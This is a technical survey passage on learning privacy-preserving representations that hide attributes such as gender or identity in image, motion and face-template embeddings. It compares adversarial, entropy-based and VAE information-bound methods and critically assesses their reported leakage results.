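For attributes with more than two values, Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, illustrate the problem with two possible adversary outputs over three classes, one with probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and the other with 0.33 for each class. If the first class is the true one, both outputs have the same cross-entropy, so the min-max objective treats them as equally private. But the first output makes the third class about three times as likely as the second, while the uniform output reveals nothing about the class.

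Their remedy, maximum-entropy training, rewards the encoder for making the adversary's answer as even as possible. The adversary still minimises its own cross-entropy, while the encoder and task classifier solve

$$\min_{E,C}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(E,C)\;+\;\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_A(s\mid z)\,\Vert\,U\big)$$

Here $q_A(s\mid z)$ is the adversary's predicted distribution over the attribute's classes, $U$ is the uniform distribution over those classes, and the divergence is zero only when the two are equal. The encoder's privacy term no longer uses the true attribute, so the encoder can also learn from examples without that label. In a model with one weight each for the encoder, classifier and adversary, Roy and Boddeti found that training with the original objective could circle the solution without reaching it, while training with theirs converged.

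They also trained new attackers after fixing the encoder, so their comparisons do not depend on the attacker used in training. One test used photos of 38 people. The task was to recognise the person, and the hidden attribute was which of five directions the light came from. Task accuracy was 89% with both the original and maximum entropy objectives. The attacker's accuracy was 57% with the original objective and 40% with maximum entropy, which is still twice the 20% expected from guessing. On census records, maximum entropy lowered the accuracy of gender inference only from 67.7% to 65.5%.

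Equal probabilities are the right target only when the classes are equally common. If 70% of people in the data are women, an adversary that has learned nothing from the code should still give "woman" a probability of 70%. Feutry and colleagues therefore push the adversary's loss towards that of a predictor that uses only the class frequencies. Their objective also penalises a loss above that level, so the encoder isn't rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong.

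Even with this target, their encoder could not always hide identity. On drawings of six cartoon characters, it lowered identification accuracy from 99.97% to 63.63%, compared with 19.83% for guessing, while accuracy at recognising facial expressions fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. An even larger weight on privacy reduced accuracy on both tasks to the level of guessing. The characters' faces differ greatly, and the features that show an expression probably also help identify the character.

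When the task and the attribute are related, no objective can avoid this conflict. Roy and Boddeti give the example of detecting a beard while hiding gender, where a correct answer reveals something about gender.

### How DeepObfuscator trains its encoder

DeepObfuscator, which Li and colleagues designed for cloud services such as the smile detector, trains one encoder against two attacks at once. It consists of four networks:

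- The obfuscator is the encoder that runs on the phone.
- The classifier runs in the cloud and predicts from the code whether the person is smiling.
- The adversary classifier tries to predict gender from the code.
- The adversary reconstructor is a decoder that tries to rebuild the photo from the code. Its layers mirror those of the encoder.

The first two networks come from splitting VGG16, a standard image network, after its first four convolutional layers. The last two are used only for training. The decoder serves the opposite purpose to the one in Edwards and Storkey's design, where the aim is to preserve accurate reconstruction.

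Against the adversary classifier, the encoder minimises $L_{\text{task}}-\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}$. This is the plain min-max objective, so it rewards confident wrong answers. Against the reconstructor, the loss uses MS-SSIM, the score for structural similarity between two images. For a photo $x$, its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an image of random noise $n$, the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2\Big[\big(1-\text{MS-SSIM}(n,\hat{x})\big)-\big(1-\text{MS-SSIM}(x,\hat{x})\big)\Big]$$

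The bracket simplifies to the reconstruction's similarity to the photo minus its similarity to the noise. The encoder's loss therefore falls as the reconstruction becomes less like the photo and more like the noise. The reconstructor instead minimises $1-\text{MS-SSIM}(x,\hat{x})$, which makes the reconstruction more like the photo.

The noise image gives the training a definite target. A reconstruction can differ from the photo at almost every pixel and still show the same face, as a photographic negative does. Li and colleagues compared their loss with that of an earlier system, PAN, which increases the pixel-by-pixel distance between the photo and the reconstruction. In their example pictures, PAN's loss changed many pixels around the face but left the person easy to identify. The noise image works similarly to the even distribution in maximum-entropy training, since both define an uninformative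 answer.

Before the adversarial phase, Li and colleagues train the encoder and classifier together without any privacy term, then give both adversaries some initial training. The main training repeats a cycle of four batches of photos:

1. Update the encoder to make reconstruction worse.
2. Update the encoder to make attribute inference worse.
3. Freeze the encoder and classifier, and update both adversaries on the current codes.
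4. Update the classifier so that it works with the changed codes.

The cycle interleaves the two defences because training against one attack and then the other doesn't work. The second stage keeps changing the encoder, which can undo the protection from the first.

The two attacks need different information, so neither defence alone stopped the other attack, and both are necessary. Recording gender as a yes-or-no label takes at most one bit, and that little information can survive training against reconstruction without making the reconstructed picture resemble the original. Training only against gender inference does not train the encoder to remove the many other details that make a face recognisable.

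### How well DeepObfuscator hides attributes and faces

Li and colleagues tested the method on tweets and on photos of faces and drivers. The largest face dataset was CelebA, with about 160,000 photos for training and 40,000 for testing. Arrows in the table point from the undefended network's results to the defended network's.

| Data | Task and its accuracy | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing |
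|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | smiling, 91.53% after a loss of about 2 points | gender | 97.36% → 58.85% | about 58% |
| State Farm | driver's behaviour, 98.32% → 95.49% | which of 26 drivers | 99.97% → 30.38% | about 4% |
| TwitterAAE | whether a tweet mentions another user, 81.69% → 81.38% | African-American or Standard American English | 79.86% → 52.78% | 50% |

The adversary's 58.85% accuracy on gender does not show that the encoder removed gender from the codes. It is close to what always guessing "woman" would achieve, about 58%, since about 42% of the people in CelebA are men. However, this adversary had trained alongside the encoder, and in Pittaluga and colleagues' experiment, replacing an adversary of this kind with a new classifier raised accuracy from 51% to 84%.

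The results also suggest that the encoder was producing errors rather than removing information. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 lowered the adversary's accuracy to 55.85%, which is worse than always answering "woman", and lowered smile detection accuracy to 89.52%. When the code also had to support detecting high cheekbones, gender inference accuracy rose from 58.85% to 63.96%. Li and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the tasks and gender.

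Accuracy at identifying drivers fell from 99.97% to 30.38%, but the codes still contained a lot of information about identity. With 26 drivers, random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so 30.38% is roughly eight times chance.

The evidence on reconstruction is better because Li and colleagues trained new attackers for it. The average MS-SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.9458 to 0.3175 with the decoder that mirrors the encoder. Three decoders with other architectures, each trained separately on the finished encoder's codes, did no better, scoring between 0.3095 and 0.3169. *TrustCLIP* (2026) also tests its protected image features with decoders that were not used to train the defence.

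Li and colleagues also asked 40 people to match each of ten reconstructions to one of four photos. The participants chose the right person 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. With 400 answers, a difference of three points could easily be luck. The study is good evidence that people could not recognise the faces in these ten pictures, but an attacker who has the codes can train an identity classifier on them without reconstructing any pictures.

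The encoder is practical to run on a phone. On two Google Pixel models, it took about a tenth of a second per photo and occupied 5.6 MB. The main practical limitation is that the service has to choose its tasks in advance, because changing them requires retraining the whole system.

### Entropy-based training for thousands of identities

Maximum-entropy training has a further weakness when the private attribute has thousands of values, as identity does. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, argue that this training allows shortcuts such as label swapping, where one person's codes come to resemble another's. An attacker can reverse the swaps if each person has a different substitute, but not if many people share one.

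Their alternative, focal entropy, concentrates the adversary's confusion on people who look alike. For each photo, it divides the identities into a small group of the most similar people (16 in the CelebA experiments) and everyone else. Training then makes the adversary's predicted probabilities as even as possible within each group. When Klein and Nabi traced the adversary's wrong predictions, they found that it had misidentified many people as the same few.

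The encoder, part of a variational autoencoder, also splits its code into a target part, which supports the task, and a residual part, which absorbs the private information. Training uses predictors to encourage each part to keep its own kind of information, and adversaries to discourage it from keeping the other kind. Only the target part is meant to be shared after training.

Klein and Nabi tested this on all 10,177 people in CelebA, with 40 facial attributes as the task. Without an adversary, identification from the target part was 75.1% accurate. Plain maximum entropy reduced this to 6.1%, and focal entropy to 0.7%. Average attribute accuracy was 90% for both. The 0.7% figure came from a new classifier trained on the finished codes, and another with about twice the capacity reached 0.9%. These results are much stronger evidence than the failure of an adversary used during training. Still,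 random guessing would identify about 0.01% of photos, so some information about identity remained.

The target part also revealed gender with 95.8% accuracy. This was intentional, since gender was one of the 40 attributes to preserve, but using the same codes to hide identity would not hide gender.

Chance can be the wrong standard for leakage when the task and the private attribute are related, as in Klein and Nabi's other privacy test. It uses CIFAR-100, whose pictures are divided into 100 classes, such as "beaver" and "otter", in 20 groups of five. The task is to recognise the group while hiding the class. Focal entropy gave 82% task accuracy and 16% leakage. The paper's ideal leakage is 1%, the rate of random guessing among 100 classes. However, an attacker who identifies the group correctly 82% of the time and then guesses among its five classes would be right in about 16% of cases,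 so focal entropy's leakage is close to the lowest possible at that task accuracy. Plain entropy had the same leakage but only 70% task accuracy.

Comparisons with older methods need some caution because results copied between papers do not always agree. For the test with five lighting directions, Klein and Nabi list 57% leakage for maximum-entropy training, while Roy and Boddeti, who developed it, measured 40%.

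### Identity concealment on small devices

In *Hiding in plain sight*, Yao, Zhao and Ni (2026) use adversarial training to recognise gender while hiding identity. A feature extractor on or near the user's device produces the code, and a more distant server determines the gender from it. They train with a gradient reversal layer until gender accuracy is high and identity accuracy is below 10%. A local version of the training freezes either the extractor or the later networks while adjusting the other, and a global version freezes neither.

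The experiment used photos of 24 people from the face dataset LFW, with 80% for training and the rest for testing. Before adversarial training, the identity branch of the network was about 60% accurate. Afterwards, its accuracy was 3.19% with the local version and 5.10% with the global one, compared with about 4.2% for guessing. Gender accuracy was about 90% with both versions.

An attacker could do better than these identity figures. Someone who used the code only to determine gender, with 90% accuracy, and then picked a random person of that gender would be right about 7.5% of the time. This assumes equal accuracy for men and women and the same number of photos of each person. The 3.19% result is lower because the attacker in the test was the model's own identity branch, which the encoder had trained against.

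A newly trained attacker would probably do considerably better still, because the encoder is so simple. Yao and colleagues report that the part on the device has only 456 parameters and needs 21.78 million multiplications per photo. Both numbers match a single convolutional layer with six filters of 5 by 5 pixels, which would make the code little more than six filtered versions of the photo. Almost any device could run such a layer, but it has very little capacity to remove a person's identity while keeping their gender.

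## Limiting what a code can carry with variational autoencoders

An encoder that defeats the adversary it was trained against may still leak information to a stronger attacker. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) can instead penalise the amount of information in the code, which requires no simulated attacker. The usual VAE penalty already limits this amount by making the codes of different inputs harder to tell apart.

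### The information objective

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, train an encoder on inputs $x$, each with a task label $y$ and a sensitive attribute $s$. The code $z$ should maximise

$$I(z,y)\;-\;\beta\, I(z,x)\;-\;\lambda\, I(z,s)$$

The term $I(z,y)$ rewards information that helps with the task, such as detecting a smile. The term $\beta I(z,x)$ penalises any information about the photo, so the encoder tends to discard what the task doesn't need. The term $\lambda I(z,s)$ adds a further penalty for information about the attribute, such as gender. Without the $\lambda I(z,s)$ term, the objective is the information bottleneck, a general method for learning compressed codes.

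Mutual information with $s$ is too hard to compute directly, so Moyer and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. The derivation has four steps:

1. The encoder sees only $x$, so $s$ affects the code only through $x$. It follows that $I(z,s) = I(z,x) - I(z,x\mid s)$. In words, the code's information about the attribute is all its information about the input, minus the part that someone who already knew the attribute would still learn from it.
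2. That second part equals $H(x\mid s) - H(x\mid z,s)$, the drop in uncertainty about the input when someone who knows the attribute also sees the code.
3. A decoder $p(x\mid z,s)$ receives the code and the attribute and tries to rebuild the input. Its average loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z,s)]$, can never be lower than $H(x\mid z,s)$, so it can replace that term in an upper bound.
4. The remaining term, $I(z,x)$, equals the average divergence between $q(z\mid x)$, the distribution of codes for one input, and $q(z)$, the distribution of codes for all inputs together.

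The result is

$$I(z,s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(z)\big)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]\;-\;H(x\mid s)$$

The last term depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. The other two are a compression penalty and a reconstruction loss, much as in an ordinary VAE.

Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder here also receives $s$, as in ObscureNet. Suppose that recording gender in the code raises the compression penalty by one bit. In an ordinary autoencoder, that bit can lower the reconstruction loss by the same amount, so leaving it out would not reduce the total loss. When the decoder receives gender separately, a second copy in the code raises the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the best code omits it.

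Putting the bound into the original objective gives the function that Moyer and colleagues maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]\;-\;(\beta+\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(z)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,s)\big]$$

Training uses an encoder, a task classifier and a decoder. The distribution $q(z)$ mixes the codes of every possible input, so Moyer and colleagues approximate the compression penalty by comparing pairs of inputs in each training batch. After training, the encoder works without the decoder or attribute labels.

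An adversary's success gives only a lower bound on the leakage. Lowering an upper bound is safer in principle, because the true leakage cannot exceed it.

Moyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on 45,222 census records, using attackers trained after the encoders were finished. The attackers tried to infer gender, and always guessing the more common one would be right 67.5% of the time. They reached 88.8% accuracy on codes from the adversarially trained encoder and 77.6% on codes from the encoder trained with the direct penalty. Task accuracy was similar, at 83.1% and 84.2% respectively. The direct penalty therefore removed more information about gender, but a good deal remained. On a second dataset of only 1,000 records, the methods performed about equally well.

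### The variational fair autoencoder

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) had already given the decoder the attribute in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. In their model, two independent sources produce each input: the attribute $s$ and a code $z$ that holds everything else. The encoder also receives $s$, and training combines a reconstruction loss with the usual VAE penalty.

Assuming independence does not make the encoder's actual codes independent of the attribute. If the task label correlates with gender, for example, a code that helps with the task also contains information about gender. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the codes of the two groups:

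$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\psi(z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j=1}^{N_1}\psi(z'_j)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ are the $N_0$ codes from one group, $z'_j$ are the $N_1$ codes from the other, and $\psi$ computes a set of features from each code. With a rich enough set of features and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of codes. Louizos and colleagues approximate such a set with 500 random features to save computation. They also train a task classifier together with the autoencoder, because removing an attribute correlated with the task label could otherwise remove information needed to predict that label.

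They tested the method on the photos of 38 people under five lighting directions that Roy and Boddeti later used. Accuracy in recognising people rose from 78% to 85%, because differences in lighting had only made recognition harder. The better of two newly trained attackers inferred the lighting direction with 57% accuracy, down from 96% but still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

When Moyer and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they reproduced the low leakage that Louizos and colleagues had reported. But a stronger attacker, a network with three hidden layers, inferred gender from the variational fair autoencoder's codes for the census records with 88.2% accuracy, almost the same as its accuracy on the adversarially trained encoder's codes.

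*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) combines the two approaches. It starts from the same argument, that an efficient encoder should leave out information the decoder already has, and adds an adversary to remove what remains of that information in the code. ObscureNet uses this combination for motion data.

### The privacy funnel and face embeddings

A face template has to support comparisons between people who were not in the training data, so there may be no single task label that describes what to keep. The privacy funnel instead keeps as much information about the input as possible, subject to a limit $R$ on information about the attribute:

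$$\max\; I(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(s,z)\le R$$

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) describes the privacy funnel as the opposite of the information bottleneck, which compresses the data while keeping information about one chosen variable. The funnel keeps information about the data while removing information about the chosen variable, here the private attribute. Ideally, the code carries no information about the attribute but still carries some about the input. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy, and it is possible only for some combinations of data and attribute.

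*Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel, 2024) presents DVPF, a trainable version of the privacy funnel for face embeddings. The face recogniser stays unchanged, and a new VAE encoder turns each 512-entry embedding $x$ into a randomly drawn code $z$. Training maximises $I(x,z)-\alpha I(s,z)$, where $s$ is the attribute and the weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily information about the attribute is penalised. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from the code to estimate how much information the code keeps.

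A longer paper by the same group, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024), compares two ways of estimating that information. One uses a network that predicts the attribute from the code, and the other uses the upper bound described above, with a decoder that receives the attribute. The table shows results for hiding gender with one recogniser and 512-entry codes. The gender results come from a classifier trained on the codes, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The true match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts.

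| Weight $\alpha$ | Predictor: true match rate | Predictor: gender accuracy | Upper bound: true match rate | Upper bound: gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.6% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 85.9% | 74.1% | 86.8% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 60.5% | 68.0% | 79.5% |

Raising $\alpha$ lowers leakage but makes recognition much worse. The match rates would be even lower in a practical system, because the test allowed the recogniser to wrongly accept one in ten comparisons between different people. The upper bound had no clear advantage over the predictor. At $\alpha=1$, it reduced the true match rate by ten points more than the predictor did and leaked slightly more.

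The results for race are harder to interpret. With the same recogniser, a classifier inferred race with 75% accuracy from the original embeddings but 94% from the codes at $\alpha=0.1$. Processing an embedding cannot add information about race, so the two tests were probably not comparable.

### The Gaussian Privacy Protector

Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026), in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*, combine a VAE encoder with a simulated attacker. They call the system the Gaussian Privacy Protector, or GPP. Its encoder minimises

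$$w\,L_{\text{task}}\;-\;L_{\text{adv}}\;+\;0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first two terms are the min-max objective of adversarial training, with a weight $w$ on the task. The third is the VAE penalty. GPP's privacy term is therefore a lower bound on leakage, so a small value does not guarantee that leakage is small.

The encoder has two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units for digits and motion data, and three convolutional layers for faces. The adversary is a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and it receives two updates for each encoder update. To test the finished codes, Alsulaimawi and Liu trained a new attacker with the same architecture as the adversary.

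They report AUC, the probability that a classifier answering a yes-or-no question scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Data | Task | Hidden attribute | Task AUC | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | their sum, 0 to 18 | whether the sum is odd or even | 0.978 | 0.531 |
| CelebA (faces) | smiling | gender | 0.924 | 0.547 |
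| HAPT (phone motion data) | six activities | which of 30 people | 0.891 | 0.523 |

Alsulaimawi and Liu ran their three baselines only on the digits. An encoder trained without a privacy term gave a task AUC of 0.987 and an attacker's AUC of 0.943. A random projection to fewer dimensions gave 0.823 and 0.762, and an encoder with added noise gave 0.941 and 0.871. The comparison did not include the variational fair autoencoder or any other adversarial method.

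Another test on the digits suggests that the adversary provides most of the protection. Without adversary updates, the attacker's AUC was 0.891, even though the code was still compressed and noisy. One update per encoder step lowered it to 0.623, and ten lowered it to 0.508. As expected, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 8 increased both the task AUC, from 0.892 to 0.987, and the attacker's AUC, from 0.512 to 0.814.

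The digit results look better than they are, because the sum determines whether it is odd or even, though Alsulaimawi and Liu describe the two as independent. A code that reveals the exact sum therefore cannot hide whether it is odd. Their threat model also lets the attacker see the task labels, so the attacker can learn this from the sum without using the code.

The two scores look compatible only because AUC is lenient when there are 19 possible answers. Suppose a code narrowed each sum to two neighbouring values, such as 8 or 9. If all digits were equally common, the average AUC over the 19 sums would still be about 0.97, but someone using the code could identify the exact sum only about 55% of the time.

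The identity result is also uncertain because Alsulaimawi and Liu do not report how well the attack works on the original motion data. Their training and test sets have 7,767 and 3,162 examples, the same sizes as in HAPT's standard split, which puts different people in each set. If they used that split, the attacker was not trained on anyone in the test set and could not have identified those people from any code. The CelebA result also has no undefended baseline, and a larger attacker might extract more, as Alsulaimawi and Liu acknowledge.

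In a distributed version of GPP, each participant trains an encoder and an adversary locally and sends only codes and task labels to a central server. With five participants on the motion data, the task AUC was 0.887 and the attacker's was 0.518, close to the centralised results. A formal bound limits what the server can learn, but it assumes that each participant's code leaks less than a known amount, which an adversary's failure cannot establish.

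### Why the penalties do not cap leakage

The upper bound that Moyer and colleagues derive cannot certify a low level of leakage either. It contains $H(x\mid s)$, the uncertainty about the input when only the attribute is known. This constant does not affect training, but nobody knows its value for data as complex as face photos. The training loss therefore shows whether the bound is falling, but not how many bits of information about gender could remain. Some methods penalise an estimate instead of a bound. *InfoShield* (2026), which processes speech for mental health screening, estimates and penalises the information that its codes share with transcript sentences containing demographic cues.

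A simpler bound avoids the unknown constant. The attribute affects the code only through the input, so $I(z,s)$ cannot exceed $I(z,x)$. The ordinary VAE penalty is a computable upper bound on $I(z,x)$. Razeghi and colleagues point out in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* that limiting $I(z,x)$ limits leakage about every attribute, including those not specified in advance.

However, this limit is usually too loose to be useful. Distinguishing 1,000 equally common people takes about ten bits, whereas gender takes at most one, so a code limited to ten bits could still reveal gender completely. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) shows that a bound of this kind exceeds the true leakage by at least $I(x,z\mid s)$, the code's information about everything except the attribute. Tightening the bound can therefore also reduce the useful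 information, although the paper found that it worked in experiments.

The reconstruction term can also stop the penalty from working. Song and Shmatikov trained networks with Moyer and colleagues' objective and raised $\lambda$ to reduce leakage. On medical records and two face datasets, the networks stopped learning their main task, but an attacker inferred the attribute as accurately as before. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which dominated the other terms and kept information about the input in the code.

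The weights in the objective help explain this. The compression penalty has weight $\beta+\lambda$ and the reconstruction term has weight $\lambda$, so at Song and Shmatikov's usual settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, compression is weighted 101 times as heavily as reconstruction. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.01 would reduce that ratio to two. The reconstruction loss for their photos also sums errors over 7,500 pixel values, so saving one bit by removing gender makes little difference to the total. Raising $\beta$ did reduce leakage, but it too could stop a network from learning its task.

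Finally, a VAE's random noise protects people only if the system releases the noisy code. Many systems sample codes during training but later use the mean of each distribution, which gives more stable results. Suppose one entry of the code has a mean of 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The VAE penalty for this entry is less than a hundredth of a bit. An attacker who sees one noisy draw can guess gender with only 54% accuracy, but an attacker who sees the mean can identify it with certainty.

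Published systems differ in whether they compute their output from a random draw or from the mean. Louizos and colleagues made predictions from random draws because they found that the noise improved privacy. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) report that DVPF's output also comes from a random draw. Their own method, for face templates, uses noise only in training and stores a template computed from the mean, so it trains against a classifier to remove the attribute from the mean itself.

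Releasing noisy codes is not enough if an attacker can obtain many independent draws for the same photo, because averaging them cancels the noise. In the example above, an attacker who averaged 1,000 draws could infer gender with more than 99% accuracy.

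## Separating identity from attributes in stored face embeddings

A face recognition system compares each new embedding of a person's face with the template it stored when that person enrolled. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the match. The template must support this comparison, but it should not reveal the person's gender or ethnicity to anyone who steals or receives it.

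Retraining the recognition network to leave out gender would change every embedding, so everyone would have to enrol again. Defences for stored embeddings therefore usually keep the network unchanged and transform the embeddings it produces, both those already stored and each new one before it is compared with them.

Öztürk and colleagues point out that any such transformation can remove gender completely only if the template identifies people imperfectly. Each person in the data has one gender label, so a template that identified the person with certainty would also determine the label. The defence also cannot protect someone whose labelled template the attacker already holds, because the attacker can match the two templates and read off the label. Tests of leakage therefore train the attacker on some people and evaluate it on others.

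### PFRNet's two codes

*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2020) introduced PFRNet, an autoencoder that divides the information in a face embedding between two codes. One encoder turns a 512-entry embedding into a 496-entry identity code, and a second turns the same embedding into a 16-entry attribute code. The decoder needs both codes to rebuild the embedding, but after training the system stores and compares only the identity code.

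To hide gender, PFRNet minimises

$$\lVert x-D(z_{\text{id}},z_{\text{att}})\rVert+0.01\sum_{m=1}^{2}\big\lVert\langle z_{\text{id}}^{m}\rangle_{F}-\langle z_{\text{id}}^{m}\rangle_{M}\big\rVert+0.01\sum_{m=1}^{2}\exp\!\Big(-\big\lVert\langle z_{\text{att}}^{m}\rangle_{F}-\langle z_{\text{att}}^{m}\rangle_{M}\big\rVert^{2}\Big)$$

The angle brackets stand for moments, which are averages of each entry's $m$-th power over the women ($F$) or the men ($M$) in a training batch. The first moment is the mean, and the first two determine the variance. The middle term therefore pushes the identity codes of women and men towards equal means and variances. The last term pushes the moments of their attribute codes apart. The first term, the reconstruction loss, requires the two codes together to keep the information in the embedding, so gender information removed from the identity code has to go into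 the attribute code.

Bortolato and colleagues trained PFRNet on CelebA and tested it on other people from CelebA and on two other datasets. They trained a logistic regression classifier to infer gender from the identity codes. They measured recognition by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine pairs at the same rate as it accepts pairs of strangers.

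| Test photos | Gender classifier's errors | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.8% → 43.5% | 5.9% → 8.6% |
| LFW | 4.9% → 41.4% | 1.8% → 2.8% |
| Adience | 14.5% → 50.2% | 5.6% → 6.4% |

Guessing would give 50% errors, so the classifier did little better than chance, and recognition suffered only slightly. The separation was weaker in the other direction, since attribute codes alone gave an equal error rate of 23.8% on CelebA, where codes without identity information would give about 50%. This does no harm here because the system discards the attribute codes.

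With only the reconstruction loss, PFRNet's autoencoder left gender as easy to infer as before. The two separate encoders mattered, however, because when a single encoder produced both codes under the same three losses, the gender classifier's error rate on CelebA was only 2.1%. Bortolato and colleagues explain that in a shared encoder, a loss on one part of the code also affects the other part.

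### Equal moments do not make equal distributions

Two groups can have the same mean and variance and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that one entry of the identity code takes the following values for four women and four men:

| Group | Values | Mean | Mean of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −5, −5, 5, 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Men | −7, −1, 1, 7 | 0 | 25 |

PFRNet's penalty on this entry is zero. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, and because the means are equal, its loss is lowest when this entry's weight is zero. But a classifier that uses only the entry's absolute value is always right.

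Fourth moments would reveal the difference, since they are 625 for the women and 1,201 for the men. Bortolato and colleagues tried matching up to four moments and found no consistent improvement over matching two, although they measured this with logistic regression.

Matching more moments would not solve the problem anyway, because PFRNet computes them separately for each entry. Suppose two entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, but always have the same sign in women and opposite signs in men. Each entry then has the same distribution in both groups, so all its moments match, but the product of the two entries is always 1 for women and −1 for men, which reveals gender with certainty.

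Nonlinear attackers recover gender from PFRNet's codes. Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt PFRNet from its description, applied it to embeddings from a different recogniser and varied the weight on the two moment terms. At every setting where the system still accepted at least half of the genuine comparisons, the best of several kinds of attacker reached a balanced accuracy of at least 92.9%, compared with 96.0% on the original embeddings. Higher weights reduced leakage, but the system then accepted fewer than one in a thousand genuine comparisons.

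*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler attack that needs no trained classifier. It assumes that the attacker can run the defence and has a fairly small collection of face photos with known gender. The attacker runs these photos' embeddings through the defence, compares the stolen template with all of the results and, in the simplest version, picks the most common gender among the closest matches. The attack inferred gender with up to about 90% accuracy against PFRNet and one other defence.

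The attack works because face recognisers produce more similar embeddings for strangers of the same gender than for strangers of different genders. Osorio-Roig and colleagues argue that a defence must keep similar embeddings similar for recognition to keep working, so it also preserves this pattern. The argument is persuasive for defences that preserve most similarities. But recognition requires only that embeddings of the same person stay similar, and closer to each other than to those of strangers, so a transformation could in principle change which strangers have similar embeddings.

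### ASPECD and several attributes

*ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) extended PFRNet to attributes with more than two values by matching the moments of every pair of groups. It also changed the stored template. The system replaces each person's attribute code with the average attribute code of the training data, then decodes that average together with the identity code. The stored template keeps the original 512-entry format, so the system can compare templates with different levels of protection. Each attribute has its own autoencoder, and the system can run them one after the other, so users can choose to hide gender, ethnicity or both.

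The centroid is the same for everyone, so the decoded template depends on the person only through the identity code. Decoding makes the templates compatible, but it is not guaranteed to remove any gender information left in that code.

Rot and colleagues tested ASPECD on five recognisers and reported results for the best of three attackers, two of which can be nonlinear. The table shows the results of hiding ethnicity first and then gender. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the true match rates are measured at a threshold that allows one false match per hundred comparisons between strangers.

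| Recogniser | Gender AUC | Ethnicity AUC | True match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 0.991 → 0.895 | 0.947 → 0.746 | 98.9% → 97.3% |
| FaceNet | 0.991 → 0.962 | 0.938 → 0.798 | 95.2% → 92.4% |
| ArcFace | 0.991 → 0.936 | 0.928 → 0.743 | 93.1% → 85.7% |
| AdaFace | 0.705 → 0.674 | 0.738 → 0.568 | 98.6% → 97.2% |
| MagFace | 0.912 → 0.667 | 0.875 → 0.634 | 98.7% → 98.0% |

Gender remained easy to infer with three of the five. The reverse order hid gender better but made recognition much worse. With CosFace, it lowered the gender AUC to 0.778 and the true match rate to 82.9%.

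The same work, by a team that includes some of PFRNet's developers, gives further evidence against PFRNet. PFRNet removed between 4% and 47% of the gender attacker's advantage over guessing, depending on the recogniser. ASPECD removed between 3% and 50% when it hid only gender, so the centroid made little difference to privacy.

### How TEMPER trains its templates

TEMPER, the method of Öztürk and colleagues, keeps the idea of two codes but replaces moment matching with a simulated attacker that can detect nonlinear patterns. It also makes the first code much shorter. A linear map turns the 512-entry embedding $x$ into a template with $k$ entries, for example 42:

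$$r=\frac{Wx+b}{\lVert Wx+b\rVert}$$

During training, this map is part of a VAE. A second encoder produces a 32-entry attribute code, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding from noisy versions of both codes. An auxiliary classifier plays the attacker. Each training step uses four photos of each of 64 people, divided equally between the groups, and has three stages:

1. Update the auxiliary classifier three times, so that it predicts the attribute from the templates as well as it can.
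2. Add the current templates to a memory of recent batches.
3. Freeze the classifier and update everything else once.

The last stage minimises

$$L_{\text{rec}}+100\,L_{\text{rel}}+\frac{0.1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}_{r}+\frac{1}{32}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{att}}-\lambda\,H$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, the two KL terms are VAE penalties on the two codes, and $H$ is the average entropy of the classifier's predictions. Raising $H$ makes these predictions more even, as in maximum-entropy training. Even predictions are the right target because every batch contains the same number of people from each group. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of privacy.

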